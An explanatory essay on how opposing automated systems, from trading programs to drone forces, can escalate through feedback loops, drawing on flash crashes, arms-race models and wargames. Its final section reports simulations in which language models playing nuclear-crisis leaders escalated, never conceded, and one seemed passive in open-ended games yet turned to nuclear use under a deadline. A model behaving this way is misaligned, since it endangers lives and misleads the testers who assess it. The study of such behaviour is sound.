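People who run markets still disagree about whether to change the programs or the rules that govern how they interact. After turmoil in the closing auction on Indian exchanges in 2026, the head of the National Stock Exchange said traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction (Lai 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*).

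### Circuit breakers and their record

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when it reaches a set limit. The stock market had one in 2010, but the Dow had to fall at least 10 percent to trigger it. The SEC told Congress that the Dow's fall of 9.16 percent from the previous day's close was too small to do so.

Within weeks, regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares. In 2012 they approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If trading cannot continue inside the band, it pauses for five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes and lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt to a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. Under these rules, Accenture could not have fallen to one cent in three minutes.

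The new safeguards caused problems on 24 August 2015. Markets opened sharply lower after falls around the world, and limit up-limit down halted trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares and trade like a share, while 80 percent of such products had no halts. In Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, the SEC's chair says that some exchange-traded products traded far below the value of their holdings.

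Arbitrage normally prevents this, because traders can buy the cheap fund and sell the shares it holds. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares held by these funds, so traders could not easily tell what a fund was worth or sell the shares to protect themselves. Halting the funds then interrupted arbitrage again. Two sets of rules, each meant to calm the market, had weakened the arbitrage that usually keeps prices consistent. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, and all of those shares opened on time.

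Stopping the whole market avoids some of these mismatches, but its record is also mixed. The American market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and on two of them prices fell considerably further after trading resumed. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, amid complaints that investors were rushing to sell before it closed the market. A pause gives people time to check their data and find buyers, but it does little to stop prices falling if they still want to sell afterwards.

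### Later flash events

Flash events have continued in several markets. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to send a false report of explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly plunged. This resembles a common-mode failure, because one false message misled many traders at once. Flash events also occurred in the market for US government bonds in October 2014 and in the British pound in October 2016.

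A crash on the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken in November 2026 is more instructive about links between markets. Basis Desk's *Kraken Upholds Trades After 71% BTC Flash Crash on CAD Pair* (2026) reports that offers to buy bitcoin with Canadian dollars ran out over a weekend, and the price fell to C$24,250. This was 71 percent below the price in US dollars, which implies that bitcoin was worth about C$83,600 elsewhere. Bad news about bitcoin cannot explain the gap, because it would have lowered both prices. More likely, too few traders could bring buyers from one market to another in time, as Menkveld and Yueshen describe. The weak links between markets also kept the crash from spreading.

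Kraken let the trades stand, whereas the American exchanges cancelled the most extreme ones in 2010. Letting trades stand gives traders a reason to buy during a crash, because they can keep what they buy. But anyone who sold at C$24,250 lost most of the value of their bitcoin.

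## Feedback models of opposing automated forces

In the flash crash, a program sold faster because trading volume was rising, partly as a result of its own selling. Simple mathematics can show when a feedback loop like this dies out and when it grows. It also shows that two systems can each be stable alone but unstable together, which is a good reason to consider a system boundary that includes both opponents.

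### Two booksellers

In 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon had used copies from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, as Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

Programs were evidently setting both prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later the rival, bordeebook, set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, so it needed a margin.

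The booksellers' loop gain, the growth over one full round, is the product of the two pricing factors.

Loop gain: 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. Soon after Eisen began watching, the higher price was $3,536,675.57. It peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, which is what eight more rounds would produce. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own price to $134.97 in response.

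Neither pricing rule is unstable by itself. If either seller had kept its price at $100, the other's would have stayed constant too, at $127.06 for bordeebook or $99.83 for profnath. A reviewer who read only profnath's program would have seen a tiny discount and no reason to worry, but any rival with a markup above 0.17 percent would have pushed the loop gain past 1. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb.

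### The small-gain theorem

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, applies to two stable systems connected so that each one's output is the other's input. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify an input. If the product of the two gains is less than 1, the connected pair is also stable.

Suppose force A never launches more than 0.8 drones for each drone that force B launches, and B never launches more than 1.5 for each of A's. The product of these two limits is 1.2, so the theorem does not guarantee that the exchange will die out. If A's engineers reduce its limit to 0.6, the product falls to 0.9, which is below 1, and the exchange must die out.

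A's engineers could do this without seeing B's software, as long as they had a reliable upper limit on B's response. They could then keep A's gain below 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. This partly answers the objection that no state can inspect its opponent's weapons. But the limit has to hold in every situation, including ones in which nobody has seen B's weapons operate, and intelligence agencies would find that very hard to establish.

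The theorem can show that a pair is safe but not that it is dangerous, because the gains measure the worst-case size of each response and not whether it adds to a disturbance or counteracts it. If A launches more drones when B does, but B pulls back when A launches more, the exchange may settle even though the product of their gains is greater than 1.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known model of two hostile powers reacting to each other is a pair of equations that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began working on during the First World War.

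dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms, and the left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which that level changes. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly cost and fatigue hold each side back. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which push a side to arm regardless of what the other does.

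Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that Richardson never said exactly what the variables stood for, which made the model easy to reuse and hard to test. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", a description that arguably fits software better than governments. For automated forces, *x* and *y* could be the number of drones each side has in the air, and *a* and *b* could be the rates at which drones return to base.

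If *y* stays fixed, *x* settles at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so each drone added to *y* eventually adds *k*/*a* drones to *x*. Likewise, each drone added to *x* eventually adds *l*/*b* drones to *y*. The loop gain is the product of these two ratios, *kl*/*ab*, which is less than 1 when *ab* > *kl*, Richardson's condition for stability.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 per minute, *g* and *h* are both 10 drones per minute, and neither side starts with any drones in the air. If *k* and *l* are both 0.8, then *ab* = 1 and *kl* = 0.64, so the pair is stable. If *k* and *l* are both 1.2, then *kl* = 1.44 and the pair is unstable.

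| Minutes | Drones on each side, k = l = 0.8 | Drones on each side, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 86 |
| 10 | 43 | 319 |
| 20 | 49 | 2,680 |
| Eventually | 50 | No limit |

In both cases, either force would settle at 10 drones if it had no opponent. Testing one force alone would therefore not distinguish the stable pair from the unstable one. The stable pair can still cause harm, because mutual reaction raises each side from 10 drones to 50. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the formula for this balance point.

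x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) = (10 + 8)/(1 − 0.64) = 50

An unstable pair can escalate without limit even if neither side has a grievance. Suppose *k* and *l* are 1.2 and both grievances are −10, so each side would prefer to stand down. The balance point is again 50, but now it is a tipping point. If both sides have 40 drones in the air, the numbers shrink to zero, and if both have 60, they grow without limit. A false alarm that launched enough drones could therefore start an escalation that neither government wanted.

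Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. For example, suppose *a* is 1 for each of three forces and each reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them are stable, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than 1. With all three, each force reacts to two others with a combined strength of 1.2, and the numbers grow. Drawing the boundary around two opponents could therefore miss an instability that involves an ally or a neighbour.

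Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the other's arms and its own. He rejected it as a description of the world because it is always stable, and arms races do happen. It might be more useful to a designer, since forces programmed only to close the gap would not escalate without limit in this model, while forces programmed to stay 20 percent ahead of each other could.

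The evidence that real countries follow the equations is weak. Richardson tested them on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which grew from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase rose almost linearly with the total, as the unstable case predicts, but his graph had only four points. Smith adds that pressures inside each country or a shared reaction to a third country could produce the same growth. Later studies found limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then broke down. The equations can show that two restrained forces might escalate together, but they are a poor basis for predicting whether a particular pair will.

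### Chains of events

Richardson's variables change smoothly, but attacks are separate events, which branching models count individually. The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. An initial event triggers *n* others on average, those trigger *n*² more, and so on. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, gives the average total number of events when *n* is less than 1.

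1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

One event therefore leads to an average total of 5 events, including itself, if *n* is 0.8, and 20 if *n* is 0.95. If each attack by either of two opponents triggers *n* attacks by the other, a full round has two steps, so the loop gain is *n*², or 0.81 when *n* is 0.9.

Chain lengths vary widely around these averages. If the number of direct responses to each event follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, then at *n* = 0.95 about 39 percent of initial events trigger no response, and a few very long chains bring the average up to 20.

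Even when *n* is above 1, most chains may stop by themselves. At *n* = 1.1, about 82 percent do. The chains started by ten false alarms in a row would all stop by themselves about 14 percent of the time.

Chance that ten chains all die out: 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent

Two forces could therefore go through years of minor incidents and appear stable, even though the next incident could set off a chain reaction that continues until something outside the model stops it.

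### Estimates from the futures market

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) estimated the branching ratio from 24 million price changes in the E-mini, the contract in which the flash crash began. They fitted a Hawkes model, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, to periods of 10 to 30 minutes. The ratio was about 0.3 from 1998 to early 2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, a rise they attribute to algorithmic trading. In a steady market, the ratio also equals the share of events that earlier events triggered, so they conclude that more than 70 percent of recent price changes were reactions to other price changes, not to news.

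During the flash crash the ratio reached 0.95, compared with an earlier average of 0.72. In the model, this means an initial price change led to a total of 20 changes, up from about 3.6. Nine days before the crash, prices had fallen by a similar amount after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, but the ratio stayed within its normal range. This contrast is some evidence that the ratio can distinguish price changes caused by news from those caused by earlier price changes.

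Filimonov and Sornette hoped the ratio could also warn of crashes. At about 2:30 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, it was already higher than 95 percent of usual readings. But if one reading in 20 is that high, taking a reading every five minutes would produce about four such warnings on an ordinary trading day.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, dispute the rise. They allowed events to have much longer-lasting effects, fitted the model to two months of data at a time, and got a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They argue that the shorter periods Filimonov and Sornette used cut off slow reactions, and that the ratio seemed to rise because more reactions fell within 30 minutes as trading sped up. To test this, they generated artificial data with a true ratio of 1 and ever faster reactions, then applied the earlier method. The estimated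 ratio was below 1 and rose over the years, much as Filimonov and Sornette had reported. Both teams agree that short-term feedback increased.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that the ratio of 1 was an artefact. They combined stretches of purely random events, some busier than others. No event triggered any other, so the true ratio was 0, but the fitted ratio was close to 1 because the model treated busy periods as chains of reactions.

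Later work supports this reply. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, allowed the rate of outside events to vary and strongly rejected a ratio of 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that treating that rate as constant can raise the estimated ratio by as much as 0.3 when the data span several days. Sornette co-authored both studies, so they are not independent. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* reports a ratio of about 0.80 for recent futures data, but it also assumes that the effects of an event fade quickly, the assumption that Hardiman and colleagues challenged.

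More data may not settle the matter soon. Herrera-Marín (2026) proves in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* that slow reactions cannot be reliably separated from outside events in a finite record. In the worst case, halving the error takes more than eight times as much data, compared with four times in most statistical problems.

In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) later raised a different problem, that standard methods assume the ratio stays below 1. The ratio cannot stay above 1 forever, but it can do so temporarily while the number of events remains finite. Sornette simulated a process whose ratio briefly jumped from 0.65 to 1.35 before falling back, and a standard fit typically gave 0.96. The flash crash estimate of 0.95 could similarly have missed a few minutes above 1, although Sornette applied the new method to an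 epidemic, not the crash.

In that epidemic, the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, people in one group of hospital cases each infected about 3.9 others on average. That average had fallen below 1 by 28 May, but new cases had not yet peaked because people infected earlier were still falling ill. In an exchange of fire, attacks could likewise keep increasing for a time after the feedback driving them had weakened, so a commander who judged the danger by counting attacks would be relying on old information.

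Researchers with millions of time-stamped events still disagree over whether the market's ratio is nearer 0.8 or 1. In the model, chains average five events at a ratio of 0.8 and have no finite average length at a ratio of 1. Military analysts have far fewer events to work with, so they should probably give a range for the loop gain of two opposing forces rather than a single figure.

### How far a disturbance grows before people intervene

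A loop gain above 1 is most dangerous when many rounds pass before anyone can intervene. If two automated forces complete a round every 2 seconds, and a commander needs 60 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and stop one of them, 30 rounds will pass in that time.

Gain of 1.1: 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17

Gain of 0.9: 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

The disturbance grows to about 17 times its original size in one case and shrinks to about 4 percent of it in the other. The table also includes a commander who needs only 10 seconds, enough time for five rounds.

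| Loop gain | After 10 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 times | 0.04 times |
| 1.0 | No change | No change |
| 1.1 | 1.6 times | 17 times |
| 1.5 | 7.6 times | About 192,000 times |

The total harm also depends on the attacks carried out in every round. If a disturbance starts with one mistaken attack, the side that made it carries out about 164 attacks in 30 rounds at a gain of 1.1. At a gain of 0.9 it still carries out almost ten, so a stable loop can do serious damage before it settles.

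The number of rounds before anyone can intervene is a reasonable measure of how tightly two opponents are coupled. Either side can reduce this number alone, because its reaction time is part of the loop. If one side waits another 18 seconds before each response, a round takes 20 seconds instead of 2, and only three fit into a minute. At a gain of 1.1, the disturbance then grows by a third instead of 17-fold. But a force that waits that long may lose what it is defending.

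Reducing the gain is better than slowing the loop, if a force can do it. If a rule or a supervisor blocks one in five of one side's responses, the loop gain falls from 1.1 to 0.88, and disturbances shrink on their own. This works only if the blocked responses were unnecessary, since otherwise the force leaves a fifth of real attacks unanswered.

These figures assume that somebody is watching. Each round of the booksellers' pricing loop took a whole day, so a person had time to stop it at any point, but that time was useless until someone looked at the price. If the prices started near $135, about 51 rounds passed before anyone corrected them.

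Delay can also make opposing forces unstable. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a time lag to Richardson's equations, citing hypersonic weapons and cybertechnology as reasons why reaction time now matters more. Each side in their model reacts late both to the other's arms and to its own. Stability then requires both Richardson's condition, *ab* > *kl*, and a lag below a certain limit. They put this limit at a third of the value in an earlier study, which they say contained a mistake. For the stable pair of drone forces above, the limit is about 0.87 minutes, or 52 seconds. With a longer lag, the drone numbers swing ever more widely.

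This is compatible with the idea that delay provides slack, because delay in reacting to an opponent has a different effect from delay in restraint. If each side reacts late only to its opponent, and its own restraint takes effect at once, *ab* > *kl* guarantees stability however long the lag is. Late restraint can destabilize the system. An army that wants stability should therefore be slow to launch and quick to recall, and applying the same "human delay" to both orders could reduce stability.

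### From the models to real forces

None of these models includes measured values for opposing automated forces. An analyst would need to know how many weapons one side launches for each one it detects, how quickly, and how that changes with the situation. Engineers could measure their own side's responses in a simulator, but would have to estimate the opponent's. In the example of the commander, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 produce results that differ by a factor of about 400 after a minute, and both gains could easily be within the margin of error.

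Recent simulations of military AI do not yet provide these numbers. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a language model controls six simulated nations over 14 turns, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) uses language models in simulated nuclear crises. These simulations can show which actions a model tends to choose. But a turn in a game like the first has no fixed length in seconds, so the game gives no estimate of how many rounds would pass before a person could intervene. A simulation for that purpose would have to include the delays in real sensors, software and launchers.

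The equations also allow growth without limit, whereas forces run out of weapons. Suppose the side that made the mistaken attack has 100 drones, uses one in each attack, and faces a loop gain of 1.1 with 2-second rounds. It would launch its last drone after about 50 seconds, 10 seconds before the commander could stop the exchange. With ten drones, it would run out in about 15 seconds and do a tenth of the damage. A small magazine is therefore a protection here, as it is for a single weapon. Losses also limit the exchange, because destroyed launchers cannot respond. Frederick Lanchester's equations, from the same period as Richardson's, describe how two armies wear each other down, and Smith mentions work that combines the two models.

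Responses may also have thresholds. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which governments program "red lines" into their border drones, and one violation triggers a response that crosses the next line. A small calculation shows how such rules differ from a constant gain. Suppose each side launches eight drones whenever it detects at least five of the other's. If four drones stray across the border, nothing happens. If five do, the other side launches eight, the first side launches eight in reply, and the exchange continues at that level until somebody stops it or the drones run out.

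Under this rule, each force's gain depends on how many drones the other sends. The gain is 0 for four drones, 1.6 for five and 0.4 for twenty. Testers who sent four drones across would measure no response and might conclude that the pair was stable. The small-gain theorem avoids this error because it uses the largest gain on each side, which gives 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, too high to guarantee stability. But testers would find that figure only by sending the exact number of drones at which the response begins, and an opponent is likely to keep that threshold secret.

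## Treating both sides' automated forces as one system

Feedback models can show how two restrained forces might escalate together, but the connection between the forces is an assumption of the models. The argument for drawing the system boundary around both opponents depends on four claims about real forces, each matching a trait on Perrow's lists.

| Claim | Trait on Perrow's lists | Rating it raises |
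|---|---|---|
| Each side's sensors detect the other's actions, and its forces respond | Feedback loops | Complexity |
| Neither side knows the rules in the other's software | Indirect readings, partial understanding | Complexity |
| Software responds by itself, or people approve its advice without time to check | The process cannot wait | Coupling |
| Nobody can halt both sides | Few buffers beyond those designers put in | Coupling |

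If all four are true, the two forces together are complex and tightly coupled, even if each would have a lower rating alone.

Forces clearly respond to what they detect, since air defences exist to do so. Secrecy is also likely to last. Scharre notes that competitors have good reason to hide their algorithms, because an opponent who can predict a system can manipulate it. Experience may not help much. Reactor operators can learn from years of running the same design, but Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, points out that rival armies keep updating their software. Lessons from an encounter between two older systems may not apply to the next versions.

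The claim about automation is the most doubtful today, although it doesn't require weapons that act alone. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, imagine software warning a commander that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the narrow land link between Poland and Lithuania. The software offers several responses, and the commander has only minutes to choose. They expect the commander to rely on the machine's judgment, though a few minutes still gives the commander much more slack than a few seconds would.

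Either side can break the feedback loop by switching off its own automated forces. But no authority can switch off both sides' forces, and the side that stops first may come under attack while its defences are down.

### Bracken's coupled alerts

The idea that two enemies' forces can form one system is older than autonomous weapons. The Yale political scientist Paul Bracken argued in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay adapted from his 1983 book, that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become "a single gigantic nuclear system".

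Warning systems connected the two sides' forces, because satellites, radars and listening posts let each side detect the other's alerts almost immediately. An alert might be only a precaution, but the possible consequences were so grave that the other side had to protect itself, for example by moving its bombers. The first side could then detect that movement and raise its own alert further.

A small version of this happened in April 1978, when two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. From there they could have hit bomber bases or Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with underwater listening equipment. American commanders raised the alert level at several bomber bases and then moved aircraft to other bases, partly to let the Soviets know they had noticed. The Soviets apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their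 usual positions. The incident is good evidence that the two forces were connected, but not that the connection was unstable, because the disturbance died out.

Bracken expected instability mainly in a crisis. In peacetime, many layers of checks made war from a single failure very unlikely, and American commands dealt safely with about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 to 1982. A high alert removes some of these checks so that forces can act quickly. It also increases the number of alarming reports, and several arriving together can seem to confirm each other.

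On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American officials received several false or misleading reports of military activity. Unidentified jets reported over Turkey were actually swans, and 100 Soviet fighters reported over Syria were a much smaller escort for Syria's president. A British bomber reported shot down over Syria had a mechanical fault, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea was on a planned exercise. An American general reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

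Bracken's model for a war that starts this way was the outbreak of World War I in 1914. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books describes how Russia considered mobilizing against Austria alone. A senior staff officer objected that a partial mobilization would disrupt the plan for a full one, and the tsar ordered the full one. Germany expected to fight Russia and France together, and planned to attack France first, through Belgium. A quarrel in the Balkans thus led to an invasion a thousand miles away, without anyone's plans failing. These plans took two or three days to unfold, compared with perhaps 20 minutes for nuclear forces in the 1980s.

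People gave the orders in 1914, but the plans left them little more slack than software would have. According to the review, a nuclear war might also have been hard to stop because authority to use nuclear weapons passed to commanders further down if an attack cut off the president. Soviet leaders who wanted a cease-fire might then have had to negotiate with five separate American commands.

Bracken's reasoning applies less well to conventional forces. He thought conventional armies survived through loose coupling, which let them sacrifice one part to save the rest. Nuclear forces could not do this, because a single submarine might destroy much of the opponent's bomber fleet. By the same logic, two drone forces should be less tightly coupled than two nuclear arsenals, since either could lose hundreds of drones without losing the war.

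### From coupled alerts to flash war

By 2015, writers on autonomous weapons were describing a faster version of the same danger. *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, a Defense One essay from that April, drew on the booksellers' price spiral, the 2010 flash crash and a Soviet false alarm to warn that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war".

Its most detailed scenario involves computer networks. Country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information. B's automated defences trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences counterattack. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset thresholds that allow each side's software to attack more networks.

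People who notice the exchange may still be reluctant to stop it. Suppose each side loses 1 if both stop and 5 if both continue. If only one stops, it loses 8 and the other loses nothing. Each side then does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it is less severe if a side can stop briefly, see whether the other does too, and resume if not.

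In September 1983, the Soviet early warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. In his 2016 paper, Scharre uses the incident to show how an opponent makes an ordinary sensor error more dangerous. Soviet officers could have used the hotline to ask the Americans whether they had launched, but they could not have trusted a denial, because an attacker would also deny it.

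Later writers have kept the comparison with markets, but many present flash war only as a possibility. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes automated retaliation with missiles as something "we can imagine". Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that combat too fast for people to control was probably decades away. Most drones in Ukraine were still under remote control. He expected cyberwarfare to change fastest.

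### Whether two enemies can form one system

Perrow's ratings can apply to two enemies' forces as one system, even though the enemies have no common designer and opposite aims, because the ratings describe interactions, which don't require a common purpose. Defining a system as something people organize for a purpose would also exclude the *Andrea Doria* and the *Stockholm*, and the E-mini market, where each program served a different owner. Enemies may also share one aim, avoiding a war neither wants. The lack of a common designer is a stronger objection for remedies, because each government can redesign only its own half of the system, while a power company can redesign its whole plant.

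An exchange between automated forces can be an accident even though people built the weapons to attack, chose their rules and switched them on. Similarly, the officers of two colliding ships intend each turn but not the collision. A practical test is whether either government would have chosen the outcome if it had known from the start where the exchange would lead. By this test, if a stray drone sets off an exchange that destroys two air bases, that is an accident, even if every launch followed an approved rule. A war is not an accident if one government planned an invasion and the other's automated defences responded as designed. Some cases are mixed, because a government may want a limited strike and get a much larger war.

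The other side may not accept that an attack was accidental. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the American government called it a mistake, but Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre", according to The Forge, an Australian defence website. An accidental attack can therefore provoke the same response as a deliberate one.

Perrow's definition requires a system accident to be unanticipated, and more than a decade of warnings also makes it harder to describe a flash war that way. People have anticipated flash wars in general, but not which incident would start one, because that depends on both sides' secret rules. This is a better argument for calling a flash war unanticipated than it was for the Patriot's identification failures, which the army had already seen in exercises.

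Perrow's theory also seems to assume that everyone is trying to be safe. Scharre points out that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, while an army's enemy wants the army's systems to fail. He concludes that competition adds to the risk, through hacking and false data as well as unexpected interactions. However, sabotage is not a normal accident. If an enemy uses false data to trick a battery into shooting down friendly aircraft, the enemy's plan has worked. Counting such cases would make Perrow's theory seem better supported than it is, so an analyst should count only outcomes that neither side wanted.

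Those outcomes can still fit the theory, because hidden interactions and a lack of slack can cause harm whatever people's motives are. Even in Perrow's own cases, safety was not everyone's first priority. The captain of the *Torrey Canyon*, for example, took a dangerous route to save a few hours.

Safeguards between hostile forces are less reliable than a power plant's relief valve, though, because an opponent may look for ways to exploit them. An aggressor might advance just slowly enough to avoid triggering an automatic pause in the fighting, a problem that Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge in their commentary for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

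### How far the flash crash comparison holds

The market of 2010 resembles two opposing forces in some ways but not in others.

| Feature | Market in 2010 | Opposing automated forces |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Secret between rival firms | Secret between rival states |
| Reaction time | Fractions of a second | Seconds or less for software |
| Meeting place | Exchanges with published prices | None, and each side has its own sensors |
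| Outside authority | Exchanges and regulators | None that both sides must obey |
| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel trades | Nobody can reverse a death |
| Travel time | Almost none | Almost none for cyberattacks, up to hours for some weapons |
| Supply | Limits on what traders will hold | Limited munitions |
| Permission to act | Owners give it in advance | Commanders or political leaders may have to give it each time |

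Secrecy and speed are the main similarities. In both cases, nobody who inspects only one side's software can see the whole feedback loop.

The fund company's program sold a fixed share of the trading volume, which its own sales helped to increase. Some writers describe this loop incorrectly. The Defense One essay, for example, states that the program had instructions to sell as fast as possible. The program's response to its own sales is the most useful part of the comparison, because a weapon could also respond to activity that its own side had caused. For example, a battery that launches more interceptors when it detects more objects in the sky might react to debris from its own earlier launches.

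Traders on the shared exchange all saw the same published prices, and one computer could pause E-mini trading for five seconds. Two armies have different information about the same events, and, as Scharre puts it, war has no arbiter to call "time out". Markets also have a natural brake, because low prices attract buyers. In war, heavy losses may persuade a government to stop fighting, but they may also make it want revenge.

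These differences make the crash weaker evidence about war, but they are not reassuring, because the market recovered within half an hour with help that two armies would not have.

Travel time can add slack. Suppose two forces are 30 kilometres apart and their attack drones fly at 180 kilometres an hour.

Flight time: 30 ÷ 180 = 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes

If each side responds only when the other's drones arrive, a full round takes at least 20 minutes, which is enough time for a telephone call. But sensors may detect a launch within seconds. If both sides respond to launches and a round takes two seconds, 300 rounds could pass before the first drone arrives, provided neither side runs out of drones. Travel time therefore helps people stop the exchange only if forces wait for weapons to arrive or can recall those they have launched. It hardly helps with cyberattacks or lasers.

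Limited munitions can stop an exchange, but limits don't always have a calming effect. In the flash crash, high-frequency traders sold partly because they had reached the most they wanted to hold. Similarly, a commander who expects to lose some launchers may fire them before they are destroyed.

Political authorization could make the largest difference. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Some conventional air defences, however, have had automatic modes for decades. Human involvement also does not always slow events down. Brown, Gould and Hamilton point out that investors who sold during the flash crash made it worse.

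The crash also says little about how often armed forces would have an accident of this kind.

### Evidence from wargames

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, draws on a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. If real commanders did this, they would tighten the coupling during a crisis, much as Bracken feared they would by raising alerts. But the study was exploratory, and one game can show how escalation might happen without showing how likely it is.

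*Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test that the think tank CSIS ran in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, led a fictional nuclear power, Green State, in a crisis with a rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and told only one group how advanced Purple State's artificial intelligence was. In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 percent of players in each group combined different kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure.

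The CSIS game is useful evidence about how experienced people react to uncertainty about a rival's technology, but it barely tests the idea of a flash war. CSIS scripted Purple State's moves, so no feedback loop could form, and the players had time to talk. The sample was also so small that, if the groups were about equal in size, the share of players making a given choice would have had to differ between groups by around 36 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

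Other games suggest that automation can calm a crisis. In wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, summarized in The Forge, players retaliated less aggressively when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft. In a game reported by Breaking Defense (2024), experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety protocols for its uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to. That conclusion fits the feedback models, in which either side can weaken the loop on its own.

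A better test would vary both the opponent and the time available. Researchers could randomly assign teams to face either a scripted opponent or a live one with automated forces, and impose a pause before each response in half of the games. If the two-sided explanation is right, escalation should be worst against live opponents without a pause. This test would be hard to make realistic because, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) notes, the relevant military software is classified and some of it does not exist yet.

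### Language models in simulated crises

Some recent studies replace human players with language models. *AI Arms and Influence* describes 21 simulated nuclear crises, totaling 329 turns, in which three models played the leaders of opposing states. In each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a malfunction or an unauthorized act. The simulation told only that model about the accident, so the attack looked deliberate to its opponent.

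The models never made concessions or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. One model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. Testers who ran only open-ended games would have badly misjudged it.

This is closer than the CSIS game to a test of a two-sided system, because both sides reacted to each other. But the models played political leaders, not the software that controls weapons. Every game also had a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues more broadly that abstract scenarios reveal little about how real conflicts escalate. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that wargames are valuable mainly for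 what they reveal about people, which a game between models cannot show.

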